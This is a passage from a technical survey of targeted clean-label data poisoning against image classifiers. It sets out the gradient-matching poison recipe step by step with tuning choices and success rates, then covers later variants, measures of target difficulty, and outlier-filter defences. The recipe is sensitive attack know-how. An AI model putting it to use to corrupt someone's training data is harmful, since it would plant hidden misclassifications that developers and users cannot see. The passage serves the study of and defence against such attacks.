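$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\;g_p(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p(\Delta)\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. Both gradients cover the weights of every layer. The weights $\theta$ are those of a surrogate model trained on clean data, and they stay fixed while the attacker minimises $\mathcal B$:

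1. Choose $P$ images from the base class and give each a random change within the limit $\varepsilon$.
2. Randomly shift, crop and perhaps flip each poison, then compute $\mathcal B$.
3. Find how $\mathcal B$ changes with each pixel and take one step with signed Adam. Adam is a standard optimiser that averages gradients over recent steps, and "signed" means that it uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, not its size.
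4. Return any pixel that has moved too far to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 250 rounds.
6. Start again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

Step 3 requires second derivatives, because $\mathcal B$ is computed from gradients with respect to the weights and the attacker needs its gradient with respect to the pixels. This still takes much less compute than simulating training. Only the poisons and the target enter the calculation, so the compute grows with the number of poisons, not the size of the dataset.

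The random crops in step 2 make the attack much more successful against victims that augment their images. With a limit of 16/255 and a budget of 1%, the attack always succeeded on victims that did not augment. When the victims augmented but the attacker did not, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91.25% when the attacker applied the same kind of augmentation while computing the poisons, tracing each pixel's effect through the shift or crop. Cutting the rounds from 250 to 50 reduced the success rate to 40%.

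An attacker can also average over several surrogates. Geiping and colleagues found that this brings a modest but steady gain but takes much more computation, since each surrogate must be trained separately. They concluded that augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight, which reached 78.75% without it. But their table lists that figure under victims trained without augmentation, so the comparison may not be fair.

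Poisons can also be made to match the size of the target's gradient as well as its direction, by minimising the squared distance between the two gradients. On a ResNet-18, this lowered the attack's success rate to 61.25%. It worked better than matching direction alone only on versions of the network with less than a quarter of the usual width.

### Why matching features also matches gradients

A short derivation shows how closely the two kinds of attack are related in the final layer. Let $\phi$ be a sample's features and $W$ the final layer's weights, with one row for each class. The class scores are $z=W\phi$, and the network turns them into probabilities:

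$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For a sample with label $y$, the usual loss is

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to the score of class $c$ gives $p_c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the label. Each score is the product of a row of $W$ and the features, so the gradient for that row is this difference times $\phi$. For all the rows together,

$$\nabla_W L=(p-e_y)\,\phi^{\top}$$

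Here $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a list with 1 in the label's position and 0 everywhere else.

If a ship has the same features as the frog, the final layer computes the same scores for both, so $p$ is the same. The poison's real label is "ship", which is also the label the attacker wants the frog to get, so $e_y$ is the same too. For any $W$, the poison therefore gives the final layer the same gradient as the frog would if it were labelled "ship". In transfer learning, where the features are fixed, the match lasts for the whole training run.

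Yang and colleagues likewise note that a linear layer's gradient is proportional to the features, so attacks that match features also align gradients.

With a single poison, the reverse is almost true as well. The gradient is a product of two lists of numbers, so the cosine between two such gradients is the product of two simpler cosines:

$$\cos(\nabla_W L,\nabla_W L')=\cos(p-e_y,\;p'-e_{y'})\cdot\cos(\phi,\phi')$$

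For this to be close to 1, the poison's features normally have to point in nearly the same direction as the target's, and the surrogate must make the same kind of error on both images. If the surrogate confidently classifies the target as a frog, $p-e_y$ for the frog mislabelled as a ship is about $+1$ for "frog" and $-1$ for "ship", so the surrogate must also classify the poison as a frog.

Several poisons can share the work. In the earlier two-feature example, the target was at $(-0.5, 1)$ and the two poisons were at $(-0.1, 1.4)$ and $(-0.9, 0.6)$. The gradient for the target labelled "ship" is

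$$-0.62\times(-0.5,\,1)\approx(0.31,\,-0.62)$$

The poisons' gradients add up to

$$-0.52\times(-0.1,\,1.4)-0.71\times(-0.9,\,0.6)\approx(0.69,\,-1.16)$$

The cosine between the two gradients is about 0.997, although neither poison has the target's features. It is slightly below 1 because the classifier's error is larger on the second poison, which gives that poison more weight in the sum. A typical clean ship at $(1, 0)$ works against the attack, because its gradient, $(-0.27, 0)$, has a cosine of about $-0.45$ with the target's.

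None of this carries over to the earlier layers. A weight's gradient there depends on the inputs to its layer, and these differ between a photograph of a ship and one of a frog even if the final features agree. Matching features does not make those gradients match. This doesn't weaken an attack on transfer learning, but an attack on training from scratch has to match them too.

### The argument that the attacker's loss will fall

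Geiping and colleagues adapted a classical result in optimisation to explain why aligned gradients should make the attack succeed. Suppose the victim takes an ordinary step of length $\eta$ against the gradient of its training loss $L$. Let $\gamma$ be the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the adversarial loss, and let $C$ limit how quickly the latter can change as the weights move. Then

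$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{\tau+1})\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_\tau)-\eta\,\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|\nabla L\|\cos\gamma+\eta^2C\,\|\nabla L\|^2$$

The middle term is the gain from moving in a helpful direction, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. The adversarial loss falls whenever the gain is larger, that is, when

$$\eta\,C<\frac{\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|}{\|\nabla L\|}\cos\gamma$$

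(This ratio follows the proof in the paper's appendix; the main text prints it inverted.) So if the two gradients point even roughly the same way, a short enough step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's loss. The paper also claims that if $\cos\gamma$ stays above some positive value from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero.

The argument needs an adversarial loss with a lower bound, which the usual loss has because it is never negative. It also needs a gradient that changes smoothly, but in most image networks the threshold functions between layers prevent this at some points. The victim must use plain gradient descent on all the data, whereas real training uses small batches, momentum and other refinements. The steps must be short, but they can't shrink so fast that training stalls early. The paper doesn't state this second condition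 on the steps.

The team considered the strongest assumption to be that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker aligns them only at the surrogate's weights, while the victim starts from different weights and passes through many others. The attacker also aligns only the poisons' gradient, but $\nabla L$ in the argument is computed over the whole training set, 99% of which is clean. With 1% poisons and batches of 128 images, about 28% of batches contain no poison.

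Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment during real training, averaging the cosine over the batches in each pass for one ResNet-18 trained on clean data and one trained on poisoned data. On clean data, the average was positive early in training and then turned negative, so ordinary training was making the target's wrong label less likely. On poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout. This is good evidence that the poisons keep working at weights the attacker never saw, though the average can be positive even if many steps go in the wrong direction.

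Even when all the assumptions hold, the attack is not guaranteed to succeed. A gradient of zero means only that the adversarial loss has levelled off, possibly at a value where the network still classifies the frog as a frog.

### Tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a commercial service

For their main CIFAR-10 tests in 2020, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random cases, each with its own target and base class, and trained eight new victim models on each poisoned dataset. To compare attack objectives fairly, they changed only the objective and kept the surrogate model and augmentation the same. For *MetaPoison*, they ran the original code. The poison budget was 1%.

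| Attack | Six-layer network, limit 32/255 | ResNet-18, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature Collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |

Feature attacks can evidently work on a shallow network trained from scratch if the perturbation limit is generous, but they almost never worked on the deeper network. The figures are rough because there were only ten cases, and the standard errors range from about 1 to 13 percentage points. *MetaPoison* was also tested outside its usual conditions, since it was tuned for a limit of 8/255 plus a colour change. It did worse at 32/255 than at 16/255, so the table gives its 16/255 result for the small network.

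The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues is harder for the attacker, with a limit of 8/255 and 100 fixed cases. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of cases on ResNet-18, the attacker's surrogate network, but the same poisons succeeded in 36% on MobileNet-V2 and only 8% on VGG11, an older design. Using six surrogates, two of each kind, raised success on VGG11 to 35% and the average over the three networks from about 30% to 41%. More surrogates of the same kind did not help on VGG11, so the variety of surrogates seems to matter more than their number when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture.

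For ImageNet, the team used publicly available pretrained networks as surrogates. Computing the poisons took less than four hours of GPU time. With a budget of 0.05% and a limit of 8/255, the attack succeeded in eight of ten cases, each tested on one ResNet-18 victim trained from scratch.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so each makes up about 0.1% of the data, and a budget of 0.05% let the attacker alter about half of the base class. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker altered a tenth of the base class, which Schwarzschild and colleagues already considered generous. The attack does tolerate the loss of some data. All five attacks succeeded when victims trained on a random half of the poisoned ImageNet, and three of five succeeded when they trained on only 30%.

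Both papers also tested Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained a model on a customer's images without revealing the model's architecture or training method. *MetaPoison* uploaded poisoned copies of CIFAR-10 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. More than 15% of the attacks succeeded with a budget of 0.5%.

Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet with a budget of 0.1% and a looser limit of 32/255. They trained five models and tried a single target, an otter that the attack was meant to make the model label as a Labrador retriever. The wrong label was among all five models' five most likely answers, but it was the top answer for only one, which is one success in five by the usual definition. These results show that poisons can affect a system the attacker knows nothing about, but five models and one image are too few to estimate how often.

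### Which gradients an image can produce

Gradient matching requires images that produce a given gradient, and such images may not exist. The task is easy without the pixel limit. Geiping and colleagues point out that with one poison and no limit, the task becomes recovering a training image from its gradient, a known way of breaching privacy. In that case, they note, the best poison is the target image itself, which the pixel limit rules out.

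Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, studied the general problem of turning a desired gradient into data. They wanted to ruin a model's accuracy on all inputs rather than change its answer for one image. Their attacker was also far stronger, since it could access the model's current weights and add new poisons at every training step.

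They started from attacks on distributed training, where participants send gradients and a malicious participant can send any values. To carry out the same attack with data, they adjusted images so that the images' gradients came as close as possible to the malicious gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the weights of a typical network, so most gradients can't be produced by any image. An exact match may therefore not exist for a malicious gradient, whereas in a privacy attack the gradient did come from someone's image.

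The images were weaker than the gradients they imitated, but some still did a lot of damage. When poisons made up 1% of the data in each step and the victim used plain gradient steps, the most effective kind of image made training break down in three of four runs. When the victim used Adam, malicious gradients still cut accuracy from 67% to about 10% (chance level), while the images cut it only to around 66%. The attack also weakened as the team restricted the images, first to valid pixel values and then to small changes from real photographs.

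A triggerless attacker faces the tightest of these restrictions but has an easier gradient to imitate, because a real photograph with a wrong label produces it. The attacker can also spread the task over many poisons. The match can still only be approximate, because a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and 500 CIFAR-10 images have only 1.5 million pixel values. Some base images will allow a better match than others, which may be why Yang and colleagues found that only a few of the poisons were needed.

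### Later changes to the method

Several teams have since tried to make the poisons less dependent on one surrogate, one view of the target or a lucky choice of base images. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) addresses the dependence on one surrogate. The victim's retrained model will differ from the surrogate in ways the attacker can't foresee, so the attacker searches near the surrogate's weights for those where the poisons work worst, and improves the poisons there. The search covers only models with the same architecture as the surrogate, so it does not directly help when the victim's architecture is unknown.

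*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* returns to the size of the gradients. A correctly labelled image normally has a small gradient, because the network already gets it right. The cosine ignores size, so a poison can be perfectly aligned with the target and still have too little effect to outweigh the clean images. The proposed objective multiplies the two measures that Geiping and colleagues had tested separately:

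$$\|g_p-g_t\|^2\times\Big(1-\cos(g_p,g_t)\Big)$$

The attacker also retrains the surrogate on the poisoned data at intervals, which should bring its weights closer to the victim's. With photographs of cars from many angles as targets, this raised the average success rate across four networks by 19.49% over ordinary gradient matching, which worked mainly on views close to the one the attacker had used. Randomly cropping and flipping the known views did not help with new ones, so the attacker needs real photographs from other angles.

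In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generated base images with a diffusion model instead of picking them from existing photographs. While using gradient matching to make a backdoor called Sleeper Agent, some of the team had already seen that the choice of base images matters. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. In this attack, a classifier steers the image towards the base class at each step, and a much weaker signal steers it towards a gradient like the target's. The attacker then runs ordinary gradient matching on the results and keeps the poisons with the lowest loss.

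The generated images tend to share the target's colours while still looking like their own class, which Souri and colleagues checked with human viewers. The team reports much higher success rates than with ordinary base images, even with far fewer poisons and smaller pixel changes. But these results aren't directly comparable with attacks on ordinary photographs, because the pixel limit restricts only the final changes to an image that the attacker has already designed for the attack. The attacker must also be able to add new images instead of altering existing ones, which is realistic for data collected from the web.

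The original method remains a standard test. *SAGE* uses it as one of three representative clean-label attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran it 900 times against airplane photographs in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and eight victims each time. The average success rate was 78.94%, but it varied widely between targets. They gave the attacker the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, because attacks that have to rely on surrogate models are much less effective.

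## What decides whether an attack succeeds

Reported success rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same attack. The variation comes partly from the attacks and partly from the conditions under which each team tested them. To separate the two, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran four published attacks, two of them triggerless, under conditions close to the original ones, and then changed one condition at a time.

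### How fragile the early results were

The original tests of Feature Collision and Convex Polytope used different setups. The Feature Collision tests used a small network modelled on AlexNet, an older design, and ran 30 trials per experiment. The Convex Polytope tests used more modern networks and 50 trials, always with frogs as targets and ships as bases. Neither set of tests used data augmentation, and each reused the same pretrained networks in every trial. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each attack, choosing the target, the base class and one of ten pretrained networks at random.

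| Condition | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% |
| Network pretrained with augmentation and plain gradient steps with momentum | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Network pretrained on different data (CIFAR-100) | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

(The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%.) The second row is the most damaging to the early claims because it describes how most people train image networks. In the fourth row, which is a fairer version of transfer learning, one attack became more successful and the other less. A ranking of attacks under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

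The size of the dataset also matters, even when the attacker poisons the same share of it, so the percentage poisoned is not enough on its own to compare attacks fairly. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Feature Collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. When they kept the training set at 2,500 images and raised the number of poisons from 25 to 250, Feature Collision's success rate rose from 22% to 93%, and Convex Polytope's rose only from 33% to 49%.

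### What the benchmark standardised

The benchmark gives every attack the same randomly drawn targets and base images, the same limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, and the same trained network for computing poisons. In the transfer learning tests, the victim trains a new final layer on data that the pretrained network has not seen. For CIFAR-10, that means 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned, and a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. The benchmark tests the poisons on the network used to compute them and on two other architectures.

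| Attack, transfer learning | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, unknown | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

The attacker's knowledge of the network makes more difference here than the choice of attack. Bullseye Polytope is far ahead when the attacker has the victim's network, but without it the attack fails about nine times in ten. These attackers used a single surrogate, though, and earlier results showed that several varied surrogates help a good deal. (The paper's appendix gives somewhat lower CIFAR-10 figures for the first two attacks, such as 16% and 24% on the known network.)

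When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials, averaged over three architectures, a much higher rate than the feature attacks achieved. On TinyImageNet it succeeded in 32%, compared with 44% for Bullseye Polytope, but with 25 trials each the standard errors are about 10 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The TinyImageNet budget of 250 poisons is also generous, because each class has only 500 of the 100,000 images and the attacker can therefore alter half the base class.

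### Longer training and larger budgets

A victim who trains for longer is easier to poison. Yang and colleagues measured a 45% success rate for gradient matching, without a defence and at a limit of 8/255, when the victim trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). With 40 epochs on the same poisoned datasets, the rate fell to 25%. Test accuracy also fell, from nearly 95% to 92.48%, so a developer has a good reason to choose the longer run.

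This fits the explanation that poisons work through many small nudges, which have more time to add up in a longer run. But the longer run also kept its large initial step size for 100 epochs instead of 25, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training for more epochs from the effect of keeping the step size large for longer.

The perturbation budget has a larger effect. With a budget of 16/255, Yang and colleagues found that 90% of attacks succeeded after only 40 epochs. They tested this on 20 other poisoned datasets, so different targets may explain some of the rise from 25%, but are unlikely to explain most of it. Many defence papers use the 40-epoch recipe because it takes little compute, and the attack they have to stop can be weak or very strong depending on the perturbation budget.

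Raising the poison budget helps up to a point. In tests by Geiping and colleagues with a perturbation limit of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned, 95% with 4% and 90% with 6%, differences that are within the margin of error. The success rate per target falls when one set of poisons has to serve several targets. With a budget of 1%, it was 65% for two targets and 36% for four. With 16 targets and a budget of 4%, it was only 18%, but that is still about three misclassified images per attack. An attacker who needs only some of the 16 to be misclassified, no matter which, may prefer this to near-certain success against one.

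### Some targets are much easier than others

Averages can also hide differences between targets. Geiping and colleagues noted in 2020 that some images and class pairs are easier to poison than others, so they chose their test cases at random. Xu and colleagues later measured how large these differences are.

Their 900 attacks paired each of 100 airplane photographs with each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs had a rate close to that. For 58.67% of pairs, the attack worked on all eight victim networks, and for 17.44% it worked on three or fewer. The paper doesn't report the pixel limit, but a mean this high after 40 epochs looks more like the 16/255 results above than the 8/255 ones.

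Xu and colleagues then asked whether one could predict a target's difficulty without attacking it. Their main idea is that an image which networks classify correctly from early in training, whatever their starting weights, should be hard to poison. They measure this by *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA). The defender trains $M$ networks on clean data from different random weights, for $N$ epochs each, and records the predicted label of the image after every epoch:

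$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M\times N}$$

For CIFAR-10, the team trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, so an image's EPA is the share of 4,000 predictions that are correct. Yang and colleagues report that a 40-epoch run takes about 15 minutes. At that speed, training all 100 networks would take about 25 hours on one graphics processor, but the same runs score every test image.

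A variant, the *dominant prediction score*, is the share of the 4,000 answers that gave the most common label, so it can be computed without the true label. Among the fifth of the test images with the highest scores, the most common label was correct for 99.55%.

In the main experiment, the team selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each class. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the other nine classes, and trained eight victim models per attack, or 72,000 in total. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones. Other classes showed the same pattern, though images from some, such as cats and dogs, were easy to attack whether their EPA was high or low.

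Networks trained on clean data often misclassify low-EPA images, and if they already give an image the label the attacker wants, the attack counts as a success without having done anything. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such pairs of image and label among their 9,000. They removed these pairs from a later analysis but do not mention removing them from these averages. The effect is probably small. Even if every low-EPA airplane already received two of the nine wrong labels without poisoning, the attack would have succeeded about 92% of the time on the other seven.

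Their transfer learning test avoids the problem because it used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA targets and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones, while Feature Collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

A finished model's confidence is a poor substitute for EPA in predicting whether an attack will succeed. In a test with airplanes as targets and birds as the base class, two groups of targets had average EPAs of 0.996 and 0.925. The attack succeeded on 46.8% of the first group and 90.5% of the second, even though the finished clean model was almost certain of the right answer for both and slightly more certain for the second. Even occasional wrong answers during training seem to indicate a weakness that is no longer visible in the finished model.

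The effect of target difficulty also depends on the poison budget. For dogs, attacks on the two groups succeeded almost equally often at 1% (96.3% and 98.8%). At 0.1%, or 50 images, success fell to 26.3% for high-EPA dogs and 66.2% for low-EPA ones. Larger budgets did not fully overcome the difficulty of hard targets. In a test on ten of them, success rose from 63.8% at 1% to 77.5% at 2%, then stayed a little above 70% up to 5%.

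### Predicting which wrong label is easiest

EPA gives each image a single score, but an airplane may be easier to get misclassified as a ship than as a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore propose two measures that take into account the label the attacker wants.

The *poisoning distance* asks how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be to change the model's answer. With $\theta_c$ for the weights of a clean model,

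$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\; f\big(x^t;\,\theta_c-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(F(x^t,\theta_c),y^{\text{adv}})\big)=y^{\text{adv}}\}$$

The defender computes the gradient once, doubles the step size until the label changes, and then uses repeated halving to narrow down the smallest size that changes it. Computing all nine values for an image takes 1.3 seconds.

In the earlier two-feature example, the target is an unusual frog at $(-0.5, 1)$ with a score of $-0.5$. A step of size $\eta$ on the target labelled "ship" raises that score by $0.62\times1.25\,\eta$, so it reaches zero at $\eta\approx0.64$. A typical frog at $(-1, 0)$ has a score of $-1$, and the same step on it labelled "ship" raises its score by $0.73\,\eta$, so reaching zero takes $\eta\approx1.37$, more than twice as large a step.

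Despite its name, $\delta$ is a step size. The weights move a distance of $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, and that length differs between images. One gradient step on the target is also only a rough approximation of thousands of steps on poisoned ship images.

The second measure is a *lower bound on the poison budget*, written $\tau$. It starts from the altered weights that the search for $\delta$ produced, $\theta_p=\theta_c-\delta\,\nabla_\theta L$, and asks what share of poisons could keep a model there. Training comes to rest only where the gradients of the clean and poisoned data cancel. If $r$ is the share of poisons, and $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned samples at $\theta_p$, this means

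$$(1-r)\,g_c+r\,g_p=0$$

Taking the inner product with $\theta_p$ turns this into a condition on single numbers. In a linear classifier with the usual loss, no sample, however extreme, can make $-\langle\theta_p,g_p\rangle$ larger than a constant $B$, which depends only on the number of classes. So $r/(1-r)$, which is nearly $r$ when the share is small, must be at least

$$\tau=\max\Big\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\,g_c\rangle}{B},\;0\Big\}$$

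Xu and colleagues apply to deep networks a general form of this result from a 2023 paper by Lu, Kamath and Yu. The formula uses only the clean data and the altered weights, so it can be computed without running an attack. Computing the nine values for one image takes about 30 seconds.

But $\tau$ is a bound for one particular set of weights, and the attacker succeeds with any model that classifies the frog as a ship. Some other such model may be reachable with fewer poisons. Earlier bounds of this kind had the same limit. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) derived a minimum number of poisons for reaching a given classifier, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that such minimums guarantee nothing about the attacker's actual goal. So $\tau$ may help to rank targets, but a defender can't treat a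 budget below it as safe.

Both measures rank base classes fairly well on average. For each target class, Xu and colleagues compared the base class with the highest success rate and the one with the lowest. Each measure ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten target classes, and both were wrong for horses. But the differences are small compared with the variation between images. For airplane targets, the mean $\delta$ was 0.119 for the hardest base class and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030.

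### Where the predictions fail

The main experiment compares extremes, which makes any relation look stronger than it is for ordinary images. When Xu and colleagues drew 200 airplanes at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was $-0.144$, so EPA accounts for about 2% of the variation in success. For the dominant prediction score the correlation was $-0.095$, which could easily be chance with 200 images. Xu and colleagues describe both as consistent negative correlations, which overstates the gradient matching results. The correlation was stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at $-0.511$.

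A likely reason is that most airplanes have a high EPA and most attacks on them succeed, which leaves little variation to explain. EPA can still help identify small groups at either end, but it is of little use for predicting whether an attack on a typical image will succeed.

On TinyImageNet, the low-EPA images should have been the easiest to attack, but they were the hardest. Gradient matching towards one base class had a success rate of 25.0% on the low-EPA targets, 84.4% on the middle group and 65.6% on the high-EPA ones, and a second base class gave the same order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images. That is doubtful, because the TinyImageNet networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained got nearly every training image right and about 41% of the test images wrong, although they trained for 200 epochs instead of 40. The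 test was also small. All its success rates are multiples of 1/32, which suggests four targets per group with eight victims each, and the team computed EPA from eight networks instead of 100. The result is only weak evidence that the relation between EPA and attack success reverses on harder datasets, but there is no good evidence that the relation holds on them.

### Which targets are the worst case

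Xu and colleagues argue that security claims should rest on the worst case, so attacks should be judged on the hardest targets. This makes sense when the claim is that an attack is powerful, since an average success rate overstates the power of an attack that works only on images near a class boundary.

The worst case for a defender is an attacker who can choose among many targets, because that attacker will choose an easy one. Against the low-EPA airplanes, the attack nearly always worked. If a team tests a defence only on hard targets, the defence looks better than it is, because many of the attacks would have failed anyway. An attacker with one particular target, such as a bag to get through security, can't choose so freely, but the defender doesn't know which target it is. Xu and colleagues accept part of this, since they advise defenders to protect the low-EPA images first, for instance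 by inspecting them by hand.

That advice is hard to follow in the usual setting. A defender can score the test images they have, but the target may be one they have never seen. EPA also requires clean training data, and a defender who is sure their data is clean could just train on it. The scores are more useful to someone who has a trusted dataset and wants to know what is at risk before adding images from the web.

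An attacker gains more from targets that the clean model classifies correctly than from the easiest targets, which it may already get wrong. One car in the study had an EPA of 0.0275, so networks trained on clean data almost never recognised it. The attack on it succeeded in 98.61% of trials, but mostly replaced one wrong answer with another. In contrast, the clean model classified some airplanes correctly with near-total confidence, and gradient matching still caused them to be misclassified as birds nine times in ten. A defence should be tested on targets like these airplanes.

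## Filters that look for outliers in feature space

Many outlier filters score the training samples by their features before the final model trains on them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes such a filter as a score function, which the defender fits to the data, and a threshold for each class. The threshold might, for example, discard 5% of the samples in that class.

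These filters need a network that already separates the classes. In transfer learning, the defender can use the pretrained network. A defender who trains from scratch must first train a network on the suspect data, so the poisons influence the features that the filter uses to detect them.

### Distance from the class centre

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for problems with two classes. Let $\mu_y$ be the centre of class $y$, meaning the average features of its samples, and $\mu_{y'}$ the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a sample if

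$$\|\phi(x)-\mu_y\|\le R_y$$

and the slab filter keeps it if

$$|\langle\phi(x)-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{y'}\rangle|\le S_y$$

The sphere filter measures distance in all directions equally. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres, because the classes differ along that line. The defender sets the limits $R_y$ and $S_y$ to remove a chosen share of the data, such as 30%. Both filters are based on the assumption that a poison must lie far from its own class to do any damage.

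The earlier two-feature example shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the ship centre is $(1, 0)$, the frog centre is $(-1, 0)$, and the poison has exactly the target's features, $(-0.5, 1)$.

| Image labelled "ship" | Features | Sphere score | Slab score | Distance from frog centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ship | $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unusual ship | $(1, -2)$ | 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| Extreme ship | $(2.6, 0)$ | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
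| Poison | $(-0.5, 1)$ | 1.80 | 3 | 1.12 |

If each filter removes one image, the sphere filter removes the unusual ship and the slab filter the extreme one, so both keep the poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested the filters together against availability attacks on linear classifiers, in which the attacker could add samples with any label. When the filters used the true class centres, the error rate on two image datasets (handwritten 1s versus 7s, and dogs versus fish) stayed at or below 4%, even with 30% added poisons. On IMDB reviews, however, 3% poisons raised the error from 12% to 23%. That dataset has almost 90,000 features, one for each word, and most are irrelevant, which gives the attacker many ways to place harmful samples within the filters' limits.

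A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that includes the poisons. When the centres were estimated this way, 30% poisons raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the poisons pulled a centre towards themselves and tilted the slab. With 5% poisons or fewer, the defence still protected the digits. A triggerless attacker who adds only a few poisons can't move the centre far. If five of 50 ships are poisons with the target's features, the ship centre moves only a tenth of the way to the target.

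Peri, Gupta and colleagues tested the sphere filter on triggerless poisons in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019). The filter removed 509 of 510 Convex Polytope poisons but only 395 of 800 Feature Collision poisons. In both tests, the threshold removed about as many images from the base class as there were poisons, but a real defender would not know how many poisons there were. With this threshold, each clean image that the filter removed also meant that one poison stayed.

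### Removing samples with high loss

A loss filter trains a model on all the data and then discards the samples with the highest loss. It relies on poisons contradicting the clean data so strongly that the model can't fit them.

But Koh and colleagues point out that poisons need not have a high loss under the model they have poisoned. In a triggerless attack their loss should usually be low, because the model labels the target "ship" after learning to give the nearby poisons that label. In the two-feature example, a sample labelled "ship" with score $s$ has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Before the classifier trains on the poison, its loss is 0.97 on the poison and 0.31 on a typical ship. After one training step, its loss is 0.56 on the poison and 0.41 on the ship, and more steps on the poison lower the poison's loss further.

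A network that has never trained on the poisons would separate them from clean images better. But it would also have a high loss on every clean ship image it misclassifies, so the defender would discard some of the most informative images.

### Spectral Signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a filter designed for backdoor attacks. In the paper's tests, the attacker added a small mark, such as a grey pixel, to images from one class and labelled them as another. The network learns to use the mark, so the mark shifts the features of all the poisoned images in roughly the same direction.

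The defender supplies the training set and an upper limit $P$ on the number of poisons, and then follows these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole set.
2. For each class, compute the features of its $n$ images and subtract their mean $\hat\mu$.
3. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary in each direction: $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu)(\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu)^\top$.
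4. Find the direction $v$, of length 1, in which they vary most. This is the top eigenvector of $\Sigma$, or equivalently the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred features.
5. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, $s_i=\langle\phi(x_i)-\hat\mu,\,v\rangle^2$.
6. Discard the $1.5P$ images with the highest scores, then train a new network on the images that remain in all the classes.

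The defender doesn't know which class contains the poisons, so the filter removes images from every class. On CIFAR-10 with $P=500$, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes. Even if the 7,500 discarded images include all 500 poisons, the poisons make up less than 7% of them.

The method depends on the poisons changing the covariance enough to determine $v$. Let $r$ be the share of poisons in the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the mean features of the clean images and those of the poisons. The covariance of the mixture is

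$$\Sigma=(1-r)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+r\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+r(1-r)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only along $\Delta$. Tran and colleagues proved that the filter can separate the two groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{r}$$

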